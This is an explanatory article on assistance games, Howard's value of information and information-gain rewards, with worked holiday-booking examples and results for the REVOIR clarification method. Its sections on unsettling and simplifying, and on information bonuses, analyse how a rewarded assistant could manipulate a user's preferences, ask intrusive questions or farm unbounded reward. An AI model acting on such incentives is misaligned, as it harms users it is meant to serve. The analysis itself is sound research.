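# The value of information in assistance games compared with rewards for information gain

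## Two reasons for an assistant to learn what a person wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to study how a machine should act while it is unsure what its user wants. For example, a user asks a holiday-planning program for a week by the sea in June, and the program has no information about whether she would rather be alone or among other people. It can book a remote cottage or a room in a busy resort, or it can ask her.

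A program that plans a woman's holiday might ask what she wants under either of two designs. It may be scored only on how good the holiday is for her, in which case a question is worth asking when the answer is likely to lead to a better booking. Or it may earn extra reward whenever its uncertainty about her goes down, whether or not the booking changes. The two designs could be hard to tell apart early in a conversation, but once there is nothing left to plan, only the program with the extra reward still gains by asking about her.

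### The parts of an assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the definition of assistance games that later work builds on, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Assistance games were first known by that name, usually shortened to CIRL, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique that infers, from someone's behaviour, the reward (a numerical score of outcomes) that the behaviour seems to maximise. Copying that reward into a machine would be a mistake. A robot that watches people in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself. In CIRL, the robot aims from the outset to maximise the human's reward, and it learns what that reward is.

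In notation, with r for the reward, the game is

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

| Part | Symbol | In the holiday case |
|---|---|---|
| States | S | Bookings made, dates, the conversation so far |
| The person's actions | Aᴴ | Answering, clicking on a listing, turning down a booking |
| The assistant's actions | Aᴿ | Asking a question, booking the cottage, booking the resort |
| Transition rule | T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | The chance that a booking goes through or the resort is full |
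| Preference parameter | θ, one member of Θ | Quiet or company |
| Shared reward | r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | How good the week is for her, less the bother of planning it |
| Prior | P₀(s₀, θ) | How common each taste is, before she has typed anything |
| Discount factor | γ, from 0 to 1 | How much less a later reward counts |

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but both the person and the assistant know P₀. At every step, both see the state, act, observe each other's action and receive the same reward. A policy maps what a player has seen to an action, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total discounted reward.

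*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts the assistance game to assistants built on language models. It defines the shared reward as a goal reward minus a penalty for the user's effort in reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions. Each question therefore lowers the assistant's reward, because the user has to read and answer it.

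### Belief, updating and entropy

The assistant's *belief*, written b, is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. If half of all users prefer quiet, the holiday program starts with b(quiet) = 0.5 and b(company) = 0.5.

Now the program shows her two listings, a cottage and a resort, and she clicks on the cottage. Suppose 80% of people who want quiet would do that, and 20% of people who want company. The program revises its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each old probability by the chance of her click under that value of θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

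b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | θ) × b(θ)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". Here the products are 0.4 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 for quiet and 0.2 for company.

*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is. The formula comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ)

Entropy is measured in bits. An even split between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, the 80–20 belief has about 0.72 bits, and certainty has 0. Her click therefore removed about 0.28 bits. A single observation can also increase entropy. If she then clicks on a resort in a second such pair, the belief returns to an even split and the entropy rises back to 1 bit. But entropy cannot rise on average when the program weights each possible observation by its probability under the program's own belief. The expected fall in entropy is the *information gain*. For the first pair of listings it is about 0.28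 bits, because a click on the resort would have reduced entropy by the same amount.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of policies in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ, and can forget the rest of the history. The robot's belief is therefore central to the theory, but the definition of the game includes no reward for reducing that belief's entropy.

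### Why the assistant learns without being told to

In an assistance game, the human and the robot share one reward function. This gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer need not write either activity into the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this point in the first remark on their definition of the game.

In one small assistance game, a human makes two office items, and then a robot makes a larger batch. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The human can make two of either item or one of each; the robot can make 90 of either or 50 of each. A robot that ignored the human would have to rely on the average value, θ = 0.5, and make the mixed batch, worth 50. If the human and robot follow the best pair of policies, the robot learns from what the human makes and earns about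 68 on average. The increase comes entirely from choosing a better batch, since the robot gets no separate reward for learning about θ.

The human's best choice is less obvious. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and a mixed pair is worth 1, so a person working alone would make staples. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9, whereas after a mixed pair it would make the mixed batch, worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 on the first pair and gains 4.1 on the robot's batch. Choosing the mixed pair yields 51 in total, compared with 92(1 − θ) for staples throughout and 92θ for paperclips throughout, so the human should choose it whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. Someone who ignored the robot would choose it only when θ is exactly one half.

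The theorem shows this incentive in a game with two moves, and *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) provides some evidence that trained systems respond to it. The experiments trained pairs of neural networks to collect objects on a small grid. The two networks shared a score, but only one of them, the stand-in for the person, was told which kind of object counted. In the version where the stand-in lost points for moving, it scored 1.2 by itself and 3.6 with the assistant, close to the 4.0 it reached with an assistant that was told the target from the start. Across the experiments, the assistants learned to seek information, and to ask questions where that helped, with no reward for doing so. The worlds were tiny, but people who later took the stand-in's place also scored higher with the assistant than without it.

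Research on *optimal teaching* looks for the examples that train a learner best, so efficient learning is itself the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with CIRL, where efficient learning is a result of good play. They discuss a 2012 method by Cakmak and Lopes in which a teacher picks the situations that leave the learner least uncertain about a reward function. Within CIRL, that method is an approximation that greedily lowers the entropy of the robot's belief, on the assumption that reward will follow. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction for the human player, who is modeled as trying to improve the team's results and teaching only to the extent that a better-informed robot is a better partner.

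How much a person can teach the assistant depends on how it interprets her actions. To apply Bayes' rule, it needs the probability of each action under each θ, which comes from a model of the person. Suppose the holiday program starts with a probability of only 0.3 that she wants quiet, and assumes that quiet-lovers always click on the cottage while sociable people pick either listing with equal chance. One click on the cottage then raises the probability to 0.46, too little to change the booking. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that a limit of this kind holds however rational the assistant takes the person to be, as long as it assumes that she acts as if alone. In their block-building task, if the robot initially gave the person's goal a probability below one third, she could do nothing to stop it from building the wrong shape. The robot can overcome this limit by treating her actions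 as chosen partly to inform it. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes and a somewhat error-prone cook, Fisac and colleagues found that this raised the rate of correct meals from 46% to 97%.

### Two measures of a question

The two designs for the holiday program go back to two ways of measuring an observation's value, both older than the field. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's measure to experiments. He started with a prior over the unknown quantity and measured how much information the experiment supplies about it. This is information gain, measured in bits. He had in mind cases where the experimenter wants knowledge about the world and has no decision to make.

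Ten years later Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, objected to using such a measure for decisions. He pointed out that if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same information in Shannon's sense. He proposed valuing information by how much it improves a decision. His paper "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, works through the example of a firm bidding for a contract. The firm's own cost could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. With no further information, the best bid earns 27/96 on average. Learning the exact cost before bidding would add 1/96 to that average, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96.

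Learning the firm's cost to the nearest hundredth takes about 6.6 bits, and learning the rival's bid to the same precision takes about 7.6. The rival's bid takes only one more bit to learn but is worth 27 times as much money, because the firm can act on it, by undercutting it or staying out, far more effectively than it can act on its own cost.

Howard's measure, the value of information, is the expected improvement in reward from learning something before acting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build their assistant on it and reject information gain because a question can yield a lot of information that has no bearing on the task. For example, the holiday program could gain a good deal of information by asking which football team she supports, even though the answer is irrelevant to her holiday.

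Other designers reward the learning directly. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with the usual reward at the end of a conversation and another at each turn for any improvement in its belief about what type of user it was talking to. They added the second reward because a single score at the end provides very little information about which early question helped. With simulated users, in teaching and in fitness advice, the method was better than ordinary training at drawing out preferences and adapting to them. The simplest reward of this kind is an *information bonus*, which equals some weight times the information gain. Whether an added reward changes which behaviour is best depends on its exact form.

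### Unsettling and simplifying

An assistant rewarded for gaining information might increase its reward by changing what the person wants. *Unsettling* means making someone's preferences less stable or more uncertain. A friend can do this unintentionally by asking a woman, three evenings in a row, whether she'll be lonely spending a week alone in a cottage, until she no longer knows whether she wants to go. *Simplifying* means making preferences narrower, easier to predict or easier to satisfy. Social media feeds are the everyday example. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, which the New Statesman (2021) reviewed, Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, argued that algorithms meant to win clicks by showing people what they liked had instead learned to make people more predictable. His reasoning was that it is easier to choose content for predictable users. He was arguing from incentives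 more than from a measured effect. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls the claim bold and surprising and asks what supports it.

An assistant rewarded for information gain might have an incentive to unsettle a person's tastes, because once it knows them it has nothing more to learn unless they change. An assistant rewarded for correct forecasts might have an incentive to make her wishes fewer and more regular, because they would then be easier to predict. An outside observer can't easily tell learning from influence by measuring the entropy of the assistant's belief, which falls both when the assistant finds out what she likes and when she comes to like fewer things.

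An assistance game does not reward the assistant for gaining information or making accurate predictions. Information is valuable only for what it adds to the person's reward. Does this remove the pressures created by rewarding information gain and prediction directly? And do those pressures return when the person's later preferences depend partly on what the assistant does now? The 2016 definition excludes such influence by holding the preference parameter θ constant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) partly relaxes this by letting preferences differ between rounds, but it still fixes the whole sequence before play begins. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a real holiday planner, because the pictures it shows and the questions it asks may affect whether its user comes to want company.

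## Working out what a question is worth

As long as a person's preferences stay fixed, an assistant can calculate what a question is worth before asking it. The holiday program compares how well the user can expect to do if it books now with how well she can expect to do if it hears her answer first. To do this, it needs a belief about θ, a score for each booking under each θ, and an estimate of how someone with each θ would answer.

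### The calculation

The program first finds the booking with the highest expected reward under its current belief. Then, for each possible answer, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule and finds the best booking and its expected reward under the new belief. It averages these rewards, weighting each by the probability of its answer, and compares the average with the expected reward from booking now.

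Write U(a, θ) for the reward from action a when the preference parameter is θ, o for an answer, P(o) for the probability that the program gives to that answer, and b(θ | o) for its belief after hearing it. Then

V(now) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(a, θ)

V(informed) = Σₒ P(o) maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ | o) U(a, θ)

value of information = V(informed) − V(now)

The program should ask when this value is greater than what the question costs her in time and patience.

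Suppose the program assigns a probability of 0.6 to her wanting quiet and 0.4 to her wanting company. The right plan is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 0. Without asking, the program would book the cottage, which gives her 6 on average, rather than the resort, which gives her 4. If it asks and she answers fully and truthfully, it always books the right plan and she gets 10, so the answer is worth 4 more than no answer. If reading and answering the question reduces her payoff by 1, she gets 9 when the program asks first, which is still 3 more than the average when it doesn't ask.

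Real answers are less reliable, since she might say "somewhere lively" when she would prefer a quiet village. Suppose her answer matches her taste 80% of the time. She will then say "quiet" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the probability that she wants quiet rises to 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. She will say "company" with probability 0.44, and the probability that she wants company becomes 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. The program follows her answer either way and books the right plan 80% of the time, so it earns 8 on average and the answer is worth 2.

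At 60% accuracy, the question's value falls to zero. If she says "quiet", the probability of quiet rises to 0.69 and the program books the cottage, as it would have done without asking. If she says "company", the probability of quiet falls to 0.5, where the resort and the cottage are equally good. The answer still carries about 0.03 bits of information about her.

| Accuracy of her answer | Expected reward after hearing it | Value of the answer | Gain after a cost of 1 | Information gain (bits) |
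|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4 | 3 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 | −1 | 0.03 |

The value of an answer also depends on the stakes and on the other options, neither of which affects the number of bits it provides. If the right plan were worth 100 instead of 10, a full answer would be worth 40. If the program could also book a small hotel worth 7 to her whatever her taste, it would earn 7 without asking, and a full answer would be worth only 3.

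An imperfect answer to a question can't be worth more than a perfect one. *The Value of Information and Control*, a chapter section from a textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates this with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The best policy is worth 77 with an ordinary forecast and 91 with certain knowledge of the weather, so a better forecast is worth at most 14.

The value of asking several questions can differ from the sum of their separate values. Take two questions whose answers are each 60% accurate, with independent errors. Either question is worth nothing on its own. But if the first answer is "company", which happens 48% of the time, the two possibilities become equally likely, and a second answer then raises the expected reward from 5 to 6. The pair is therefore worth 0.48. A program that evaluates one question at a time would ask neither, even if each question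 reduced her reward by only 0.1.

### Why free information cannot lower the expected reward

In every row of the table, the answer is worth zero or more before its cost is subtracted. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that this holds under certain conditions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, goes through the proof and traces the idea to two manuscript pages that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

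The proof starts with a single booking. Its expected reward today equals the average of its expected rewards after each possible answer, because the updated beliefs average out to the current belief. So a program that asked, ignored the reply and made the booking that looks best today would earn exactly V(now). After any answer, that booking is still available. Choosing the best booking for each answer therefore earns at least as much:

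Σₒ P(o) maxₐ E[U(a) | o] ≥ maxₐ Σₒ P(o) E[U(a) | o] = maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is V(informed) and the right side is V(now). They are equal only when the same booking is at least as good as all the others after every possible answer. With the 60% answer, the cottage is such a booking.

The same result can be seen in a graph of V(now) against the probability that she wants quiet. The graph is V-shaped, with a height of 10 at both ends and 5 in the middle. An answer splits the current belief of 0.6 into two new beliefs that average 0.6, and the expected reward after the answer lies on the straight line between the points on the V for those two beliefs. The 80% answer leads to beliefs of 0.86 and 0.27, which are on different arms, so the line passes above the V, and the gap at 0.6 is the value of the answer. The 60% answer leads to 0.69 and 0.5, which are on the same arm, so there is no gap.

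An answer can be useful without making anything certain. Skyrms describes a proof by Paul Graves that covers observations that only shift probabilities, such as a hesitant tone of voice. The proof requires the program's current belief to equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold afterwards.

### Conditions on the theorem

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and looks for the reason in the proof's assumptions. Several of these assumptions matter to anyone designing an assistant.

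Learning must not alter the state of the world. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry but lights it to check, so it can't be used later. A question that changed what the user wanted would break the same condition.

Getting the information must also not burden the person in any way, including through delay or irritation. This condition is easy to relax, because the program can subtract the burden from the information's value and check whether asking is still worthwhile. The theorem then guarantees only that the value before this subtraction is not negative.

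The formula holds only if no one cares about knowledge for its own sake, because it credits the program only for better bookings. But the user might want a quiet week because of a bereavement and prefer that the program not know. Her reward would then depend on the program's belief as well as its booking, and a question could leave her worse off even if it led to a better cottage. Curiosity can make a question worth more than the formula gives, since someone may want an answer that won't change anything she does.

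The decision-maker must be certain that it will update correctly and then choose well. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that we have good reasons to doubt this about ourselves, and shows that someone with such doubts can be rationally required to turn down free and relevant information. In the holiday case, suppose her answers are always right but the program sometimes reads them backwards. The expected value of asking is then 10 times the probability that the program reads her answer correctly. If it misreads more than 40% of answers, it does better by booking the cottage without asking.

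An assistant that is unaware of its errors is at greater risk of losing reward by asking. If it believes that her answers are 80% accurate when they are only 55% accurate, it will value each answer at 2 and act on it. It will then book the right plan 55% of the time and earn 5.5 on average, less than the 6 it would have earned without asking. Good's inequality holds for expected rewards under the assistant's own model of the person, so it doesn't guarantee that asking helps when that model is wrong.

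Good's proof also assumes that the decision-maker does not treat its own choice as evidence about the state of the world. Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show how the theorem fails without this assumption. The subject can take a closed box alone or take a visible thousand dollars as well. An experimenter has put a million dollars in the box only if a fairly reliable test predicted that the subject would take it alone. Followers of evidential decision theory rank actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, so they take only the closed box. But they would presumably refuse a free look inside it before choosing. Whatever they saw, they would then take the thousand dollars too, and people who do that usually find the closed box empty.

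In 2008, the statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed that someone can also give up reward to avoid learning if their beliefs are ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Suppose the program gives a probability of exactly 0.5 that the user prefers quiet. It knows nothing about her sister's taste, so it allows every probability from 0 to 1 that the sister prefers quiet, and it treats the two women's tastes as unrelated. It can book the cottage or the resort, each worth 10 if it suits the user and 0 if it doesn't, or a guesthouse worth 4 either way. It cautiously judges each booking by its lowest expected reward over all the probabilities it allows. The cottage scores 5 and the guesthouse 4, so it would book the cottage.

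Now the program asks, and she replies that she wants the same as her sister. The probability that she wants quiet is now the probability that her sister does, which could be anything. The lowest expected rewards for the cottage and the resort both fall to 0, so the program books the guesthouse, whose lowest expected reward is 4. The answer "the opposite of my sister" would have had the same effect. Since both answers lower the score from 5 to 4, the program would give up to 1 unit of reward to avoid hearing either. Making an assistant cautious by having it plan for the worst case can therefore give it a reason not to ask.

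### Learning about one's own values

In an assistance game, the person knows θ from the start, but a real user may not have thought about what kind of cottage she wants, or even whether the sea matters to her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the theory to people who can think further about their own values before acting.

In this model, a person begins with coarse options and can split one into finer versions. For example, she can split "book a cottage" into "book a cottage near a village" and "book a cottage alone on a headland". She does not yet know how much she will value each version, but she has expectations. The *refinement reflection principle* requires her current value for the coarse option to equal the value she expects to give it after reflection. She can expect reflection to change that value, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall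 on average.

London and Mohseni proved that splitting her best option then has strictly positive expected value, as long as she is uncertain about the result and thinking has no downside of its own. Suppose she values the cottage at 6, and after reflection each of the two versions could turn out to be worth anything from 4 to 8, independently and with all values equally likely. Without reflection she gets an unspecified cottage, worth 6 on average, but if she reflects and picks the better version, she can expect about 6.67.

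This result guarantees a gain, while Good's theorem guarantees only that free information is not harmful, because the two make different assumptions. In Good's setting the options stay the same, and an answer may not change which one is best. Here reflection adds options that she could not previously choose between, and the model gives a tie between them zero probability. Someone who cannot control which version she gets gains nothing from this kind of reflection.

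Thinking also takes time. If the time for each split is worth a fixed amount and each split brings a smaller gain than the last, the best policy is to continue as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount. With gains of 0.67, 0.3 and 0.1 and time worth 0.2 per split, she should split twice and then decide. An assistant could help by asking about distinctions she had not considered. The result applies only while her reflection satisfies the reflection principle, so it would not cover an assistant that steered her towards an answer it had picked in advance.

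### Paperclips and staples

In the office-supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot learns from the two items the person makes rather than from an answer to a question. The formula for the value of information still applies, with her choice of items replacing the answer.

Once the person has finished, the robot has nothing more to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it should then act as if θ were equal to the mean of its belief. In this game, that follows from the value of every batch being a linear function of θ. If the person makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/3, then a robot that sees two staples believes θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3. It acts as if θ were 1/6 and makes 90 staples, worth 75 on average. The robot makes staples when the mean is below 4/9, paperclips when the mean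 is above 5/9, and the mixed batch in between.

The robot earns 50 without a demonstration. If the person works as if she were alone, making staples when θ is below one half and paperclips when it is above, the robot's mean estimate of θ moves to 1/4 or 3/4 and it earns 67.5, so her demonstration is worth 17.5 to the robot.

She can do slightly better by teaching the robot, which means making a mixed pair whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. This lowers her average on her own two items by about 0.006 and raises the robot's average to 67.78, so their total rises from 69 to 69.27. She gains even if the robot believes she is acting as if alone, because it would still take a mixed pair as a sign that θ is one half and make the mixed batch.

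If the robot knew θ exactly, it would also earn 67.78, with a difference only in the fourth decimal place. Specifying θ exactly would take an unlimited number of bits, while her choice among three pairs conveys about 1.4 bits. Those 1.4 bits are nearly enough to get the full value because the robot has only three batches to choose from.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who acted as if alone went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little beyond where that spot was. An instructive demonstrator also visited other areas of high reward, and the robot later lost less reward through mistakes. It lost the least when it assumed the demonstrator was good at the task but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed random behavior, and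 assuming perfection left it unable to distinguish between the many reward functions that would have produced the same path.

### The calculation with language models

A language model's user could mean far more things than a designer can list, and could answer a question in any words she likes, so the sums in the formula are too large to compute. REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released in September 2026, replaces these sums with samples and needs no extra training.

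One of the two tests used ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions.

1. The language model proposes five interpretations of the request and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as the belief.
2. The model drafts an answer based on this belief and rates it against each interpretation. The weighted average of the ratings, less any cost, is the value of acting now.
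3. The model proposes five clarifying questions. For each question it simulates the reply of a user with each of the five intents, 25 replies in all.
4. After each simulated reply it updates the belief, drafts a new answer and rates that. It averages the ratings and subtracts the cost of the question and the reply.
5. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it answers.

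The user sets the penalty for long messages by giving the number of words she is willing to read and write per message. Messages within that budget carry no penalty. Beyond it, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1, the highest possible rating, at twice the budget. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use "value of information" for the whole expected reward after a reply, while Howard uses it for the improvement over acting now. Both definitions lead to the same decision, because the method compares the expected reward after a reply with the value of acting now.

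Good's proof applies only when the same actions are available before and after the reply, but a language model writes a new draft each time, and the new draft might be worse. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues proved a bound on this loss. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and each draft has at least an 80% chance of coming within 0.05 of the best possible one. A single draft then falls short of the best possible rating by at most 0.24 on average, and the best of five drafts by at most about 0.05. A reply that would raise the best possible rating by 0.1 is therefore sure to help on average if the model picks the best of five drafts, but not if it writes only one. REVOIR wrote one in this test, to save computation.

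The baselines included answering directly, a common prompting method called ReAct in which the model reasons in writing and decides for itself whether to ask a question, and a vote among several ReAct samples. An entropy-threshold method kept asking until its belief was concentrated enough. The closest comparison was REIGN, which uses the same procedure and costs as REVOIR but replaces the rating of the answer with a reward for certainty about the user's intent. A second language model played the user, and a judge model scored the final answers from 0 to 1.

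The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In one version of the test, the assistant's first answer ended the conversation. In the other, the user could correct that answer, and the count includes both questions and corrections.

| Method (word budget for assistant/user) | Questions, first answer final | Score | Questions plus corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR (100/50) | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
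| REVOIR (300/150) | 5.2 | 0.550 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| REIGN (100/50) | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REIGN (200/100) | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REIGN (300/150) | 8.2 | 0.529 | 9.3 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Vote among 20 ReAct samples | 5.6 | 0.564 | 7.2 | 0.552 |
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

When the first answer was final, REIGN's extra questions improved its score very little. At the largest budget tested, it asked about nine questions and scored 0.536, roughly what REVOIR scored with two. The differences in score are small, but the range is also narrow, since a model that saw the correct answer and rephrased it scored only 0.619. Plain ReAct came close to REVOIR on this model. The 20-sample vote beat REVOIR when the first answer was final, but used more than three times as much compute as REVOIR's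 most compute-intensive setting. With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR scored higher than every version of ReAct, which hardly asked anything. On that model, REIGN and the entropy threshold needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR for similar scores.

When the user can correct mistakes, acting also provides information, and this changes the calculation. Suppose the holiday program can cancel a booking for free, and the user will complain if it is wrong. Booking the cottage at once suits her 60% of the time, and in the other 40% she sends a correction. If a correction reduces the value to her by 1, booking at once is worth 10 − 0.4 = 9.6 on average, compared with 9 for asking first. Asking is better only if a correction reduces the value by more than 2.5.

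At the 300/150 budget, REVOIR's average number of questions fell from 5.2 to 2.4 once the user could correct the assistant, and she made 1.2 corrections on average. REIGN did not ask fewer questions. At its best setting, it scored slightly higher than REVOIR (0.577 against 0.569) but interrupted the user nearly twice as often.

One result shows how much the value of a question depends on how answers are scored. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better when it answered directly, with some reasoning, than with any of the methods that asked questions. It tended to list every version of the film and the Santa in each, and the judge did not mark answers down for length. A question adds little when the answer already covers every interpretation, as with the small hotel that suits either taste. For users who dislike long answers, the reward would need to include the effort of reading them.

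The second test, ADAPT, had an assistant prepare breakfast in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given other users' preference profiles as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences after about 2 questions. Patel and colleagues, who created ADAPT, had fine-tuned a model for the task, and it satisfied 43% with 9.5 questions. A model forced to ask at every step satisfied 51% with 22 questions, and one that knew the preferences in advance satisfied 65.5%. REVOIR satisfied 59% for familiar users, but its examples included their true profiles.

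Much of this success came from how REVOIR represented its belief. The best version kept a separate probability for each possible preference, such as "prefers butter over oil". Without examples, it satisfied about 50% of preferences. A version that compared complete profiles satisfied only 33% to 36%, about the same as ReAct, even though both versions used the same rule for deciding when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not run REIGN on this task, so the comparison between value of information and information gain is based only on the ambiguous questions.

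Both tests used only simulated users. In a small check of the first test, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, and with the judge about which of two answers was better in 41 of 57. REVOIR still did well when the simulated user dismissed a fifth of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". But it looks only one question ahead, so it would ask neither of the two 60% questions about the holiday and would book the cottage.

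## What changes when information is rewarded for itself

An information bonus credits the assistant for learning about a person even if no decision improves as a result. The designer adds one term to the objective:

objective = E[person's reward] + β × E[information gain about θ]

E[ ] means the expected value. The weight β ≥ 0 is how much of the person's reward the assistant will give up for one bit of information. When β = 0, the problem is the plain assistance game.

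### The luggage question

Suppose the holiday program can also ask its user which colour of luggage she likes best. Black, blue, red and green are equally likely, and she would answer truthfully, so her answer supplies 2 bits of information, but no booking depends on it. The bonus counts this answer only if θ includes her favourite luggage colour as well as her taste for quiet or company.

Each question makes her worse off by 1. Asking about luggage therefore changes the objective by 2β − 1, which is positive when β exceeds 0.5. Asking whether she wants quiet or company adds 3 + 0.97β if she answers reliably.

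| β | Quiet or company? | Luggage colour? | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | −1 | Asks only about quiet or company |
| 0.5 | 3.49 | 0 | Is indifferent about asking the luggage question |
| 1 | 3.97 | 1 | Asks both |
| 4 | 6.88 | 7 | Asks about luggage if it can ask only one question |

The luggage question ranks first when β is above about 3.9. A program with time for one question would then ask about the colour of her luggage and book the cottage, which suits her only 60% of the time. A program that ranked questions by information gain alone would make the same mistake, since the luggage question supplies 2 bits and the useful one 0.97. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' comparison, the certainty-seeking baseline also asked more questions than REVOIR for similar scores.

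Some useless questions are also intrusive. If the program asked which of eight equally likely income brackets she was in, it would gain 3 bits. Even if she disliked that question twice as much as the others, the program would ask it whenever β exceeded two thirds. Only the penalty for asking counts against such a question, and it works only if the designer has estimated her discomfort correctly.

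### Why the questions run out

As long as θ is fixed, the assistant can collect only a limited amount of bonus. Write I(θ; o) for the expected information gain about θ from an answer o, also called their *mutual information*. The chain rule for mutual information splits the gain from a series of answers into the gain from each answer, given the ones before it:

I(θ; o₁, …, o_T) = Σₜ I(θ; oₜ | o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

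The left side also equals the starting entropy of θ minus the entropy expected to remain at the end. Remaining entropy cannot be negative, so

total expected information gain = H(θ) − H(θ | o₁, …, o_T) ≤ H(θ)

If her luggage colour is unrelated to her taste in holidays, the program starts with 0.97 + 2 = 2.97 bits of uncertainty. However many questions it asks, its total bonus is at most 2.97β.

This also limits how much reward she can lose because of the bonus. The policy that is best with the bonus must score at least as well on the combined objective as the policy that is best for her alone. The extra bonus must therefore at least equal any reward she loses, so her expected loss is at most β × H(θ). With β = 1, the program asks both questions and she loses 1, which is below the limit of 2.97.

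The limit can still be high, because a designer who describes the person in more detail gives the program more to ask about. If θ contained fifty unrelated facts like luggage colour, the program would start with 100 bits of uncertainty about them. With β = 1 it would ask about all fifty, at a total cost of 50, even though the right holiday is worth only 10 to her.

The bound assumes that θ has finite entropy, as it does when it can take only finitely many values. If θ includes a quantity that could be known to unlimited precision, the total gain may have no limit. The bound also assumes that θ stays the same. It fails if the bonus covers her mood or what she ate for lunch, because there is something new to learn every day, and it fails if the assistant can change θ.

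The assistant must also remember what it has learned, because one that discards its belief after each conversation can earn the 2.97 bits again next time by asking the same questions.

Finally, the bound depends on how the designer counts increases in uncertainty. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which trains language models to search for documents, gives the example of a misleading document that leaves a model less certain. If the designer subtracts these increases, the total reward is still the starting entropy minus the final entropy. If the designer rewards reductions in uncertainty but ignores increases, an agent whose belief moved back and forth between 0.5 and 0.8 would earn 0.28 bits on every move up to 0.8, and its total reward would have no limit.

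### Information, surprise and predictability

"Curiosity" can refer to objectives that reward quite different behaviour. An information-gain objective rewards observations that reduce uncertainty about θ. A surprise-seeking objective rewards observations to which the assistant gave a low probability, and a predictability-seeking objective rewards observations to which it gave a high one. One formula relates them:

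information gain = H(o) − E[H(o | θ)]

H(o) is the assistant's uncertainty about what it will observe. The second term is noise, the uncertainty that would remain if the assistant already knew θ. Surprise-seeking maximises H(o) alone and predictability-seeking minimises it. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) describes information gain as steering an agent towards inputs that are diverse but predictable, which in the formula means high H(o) and low noise.

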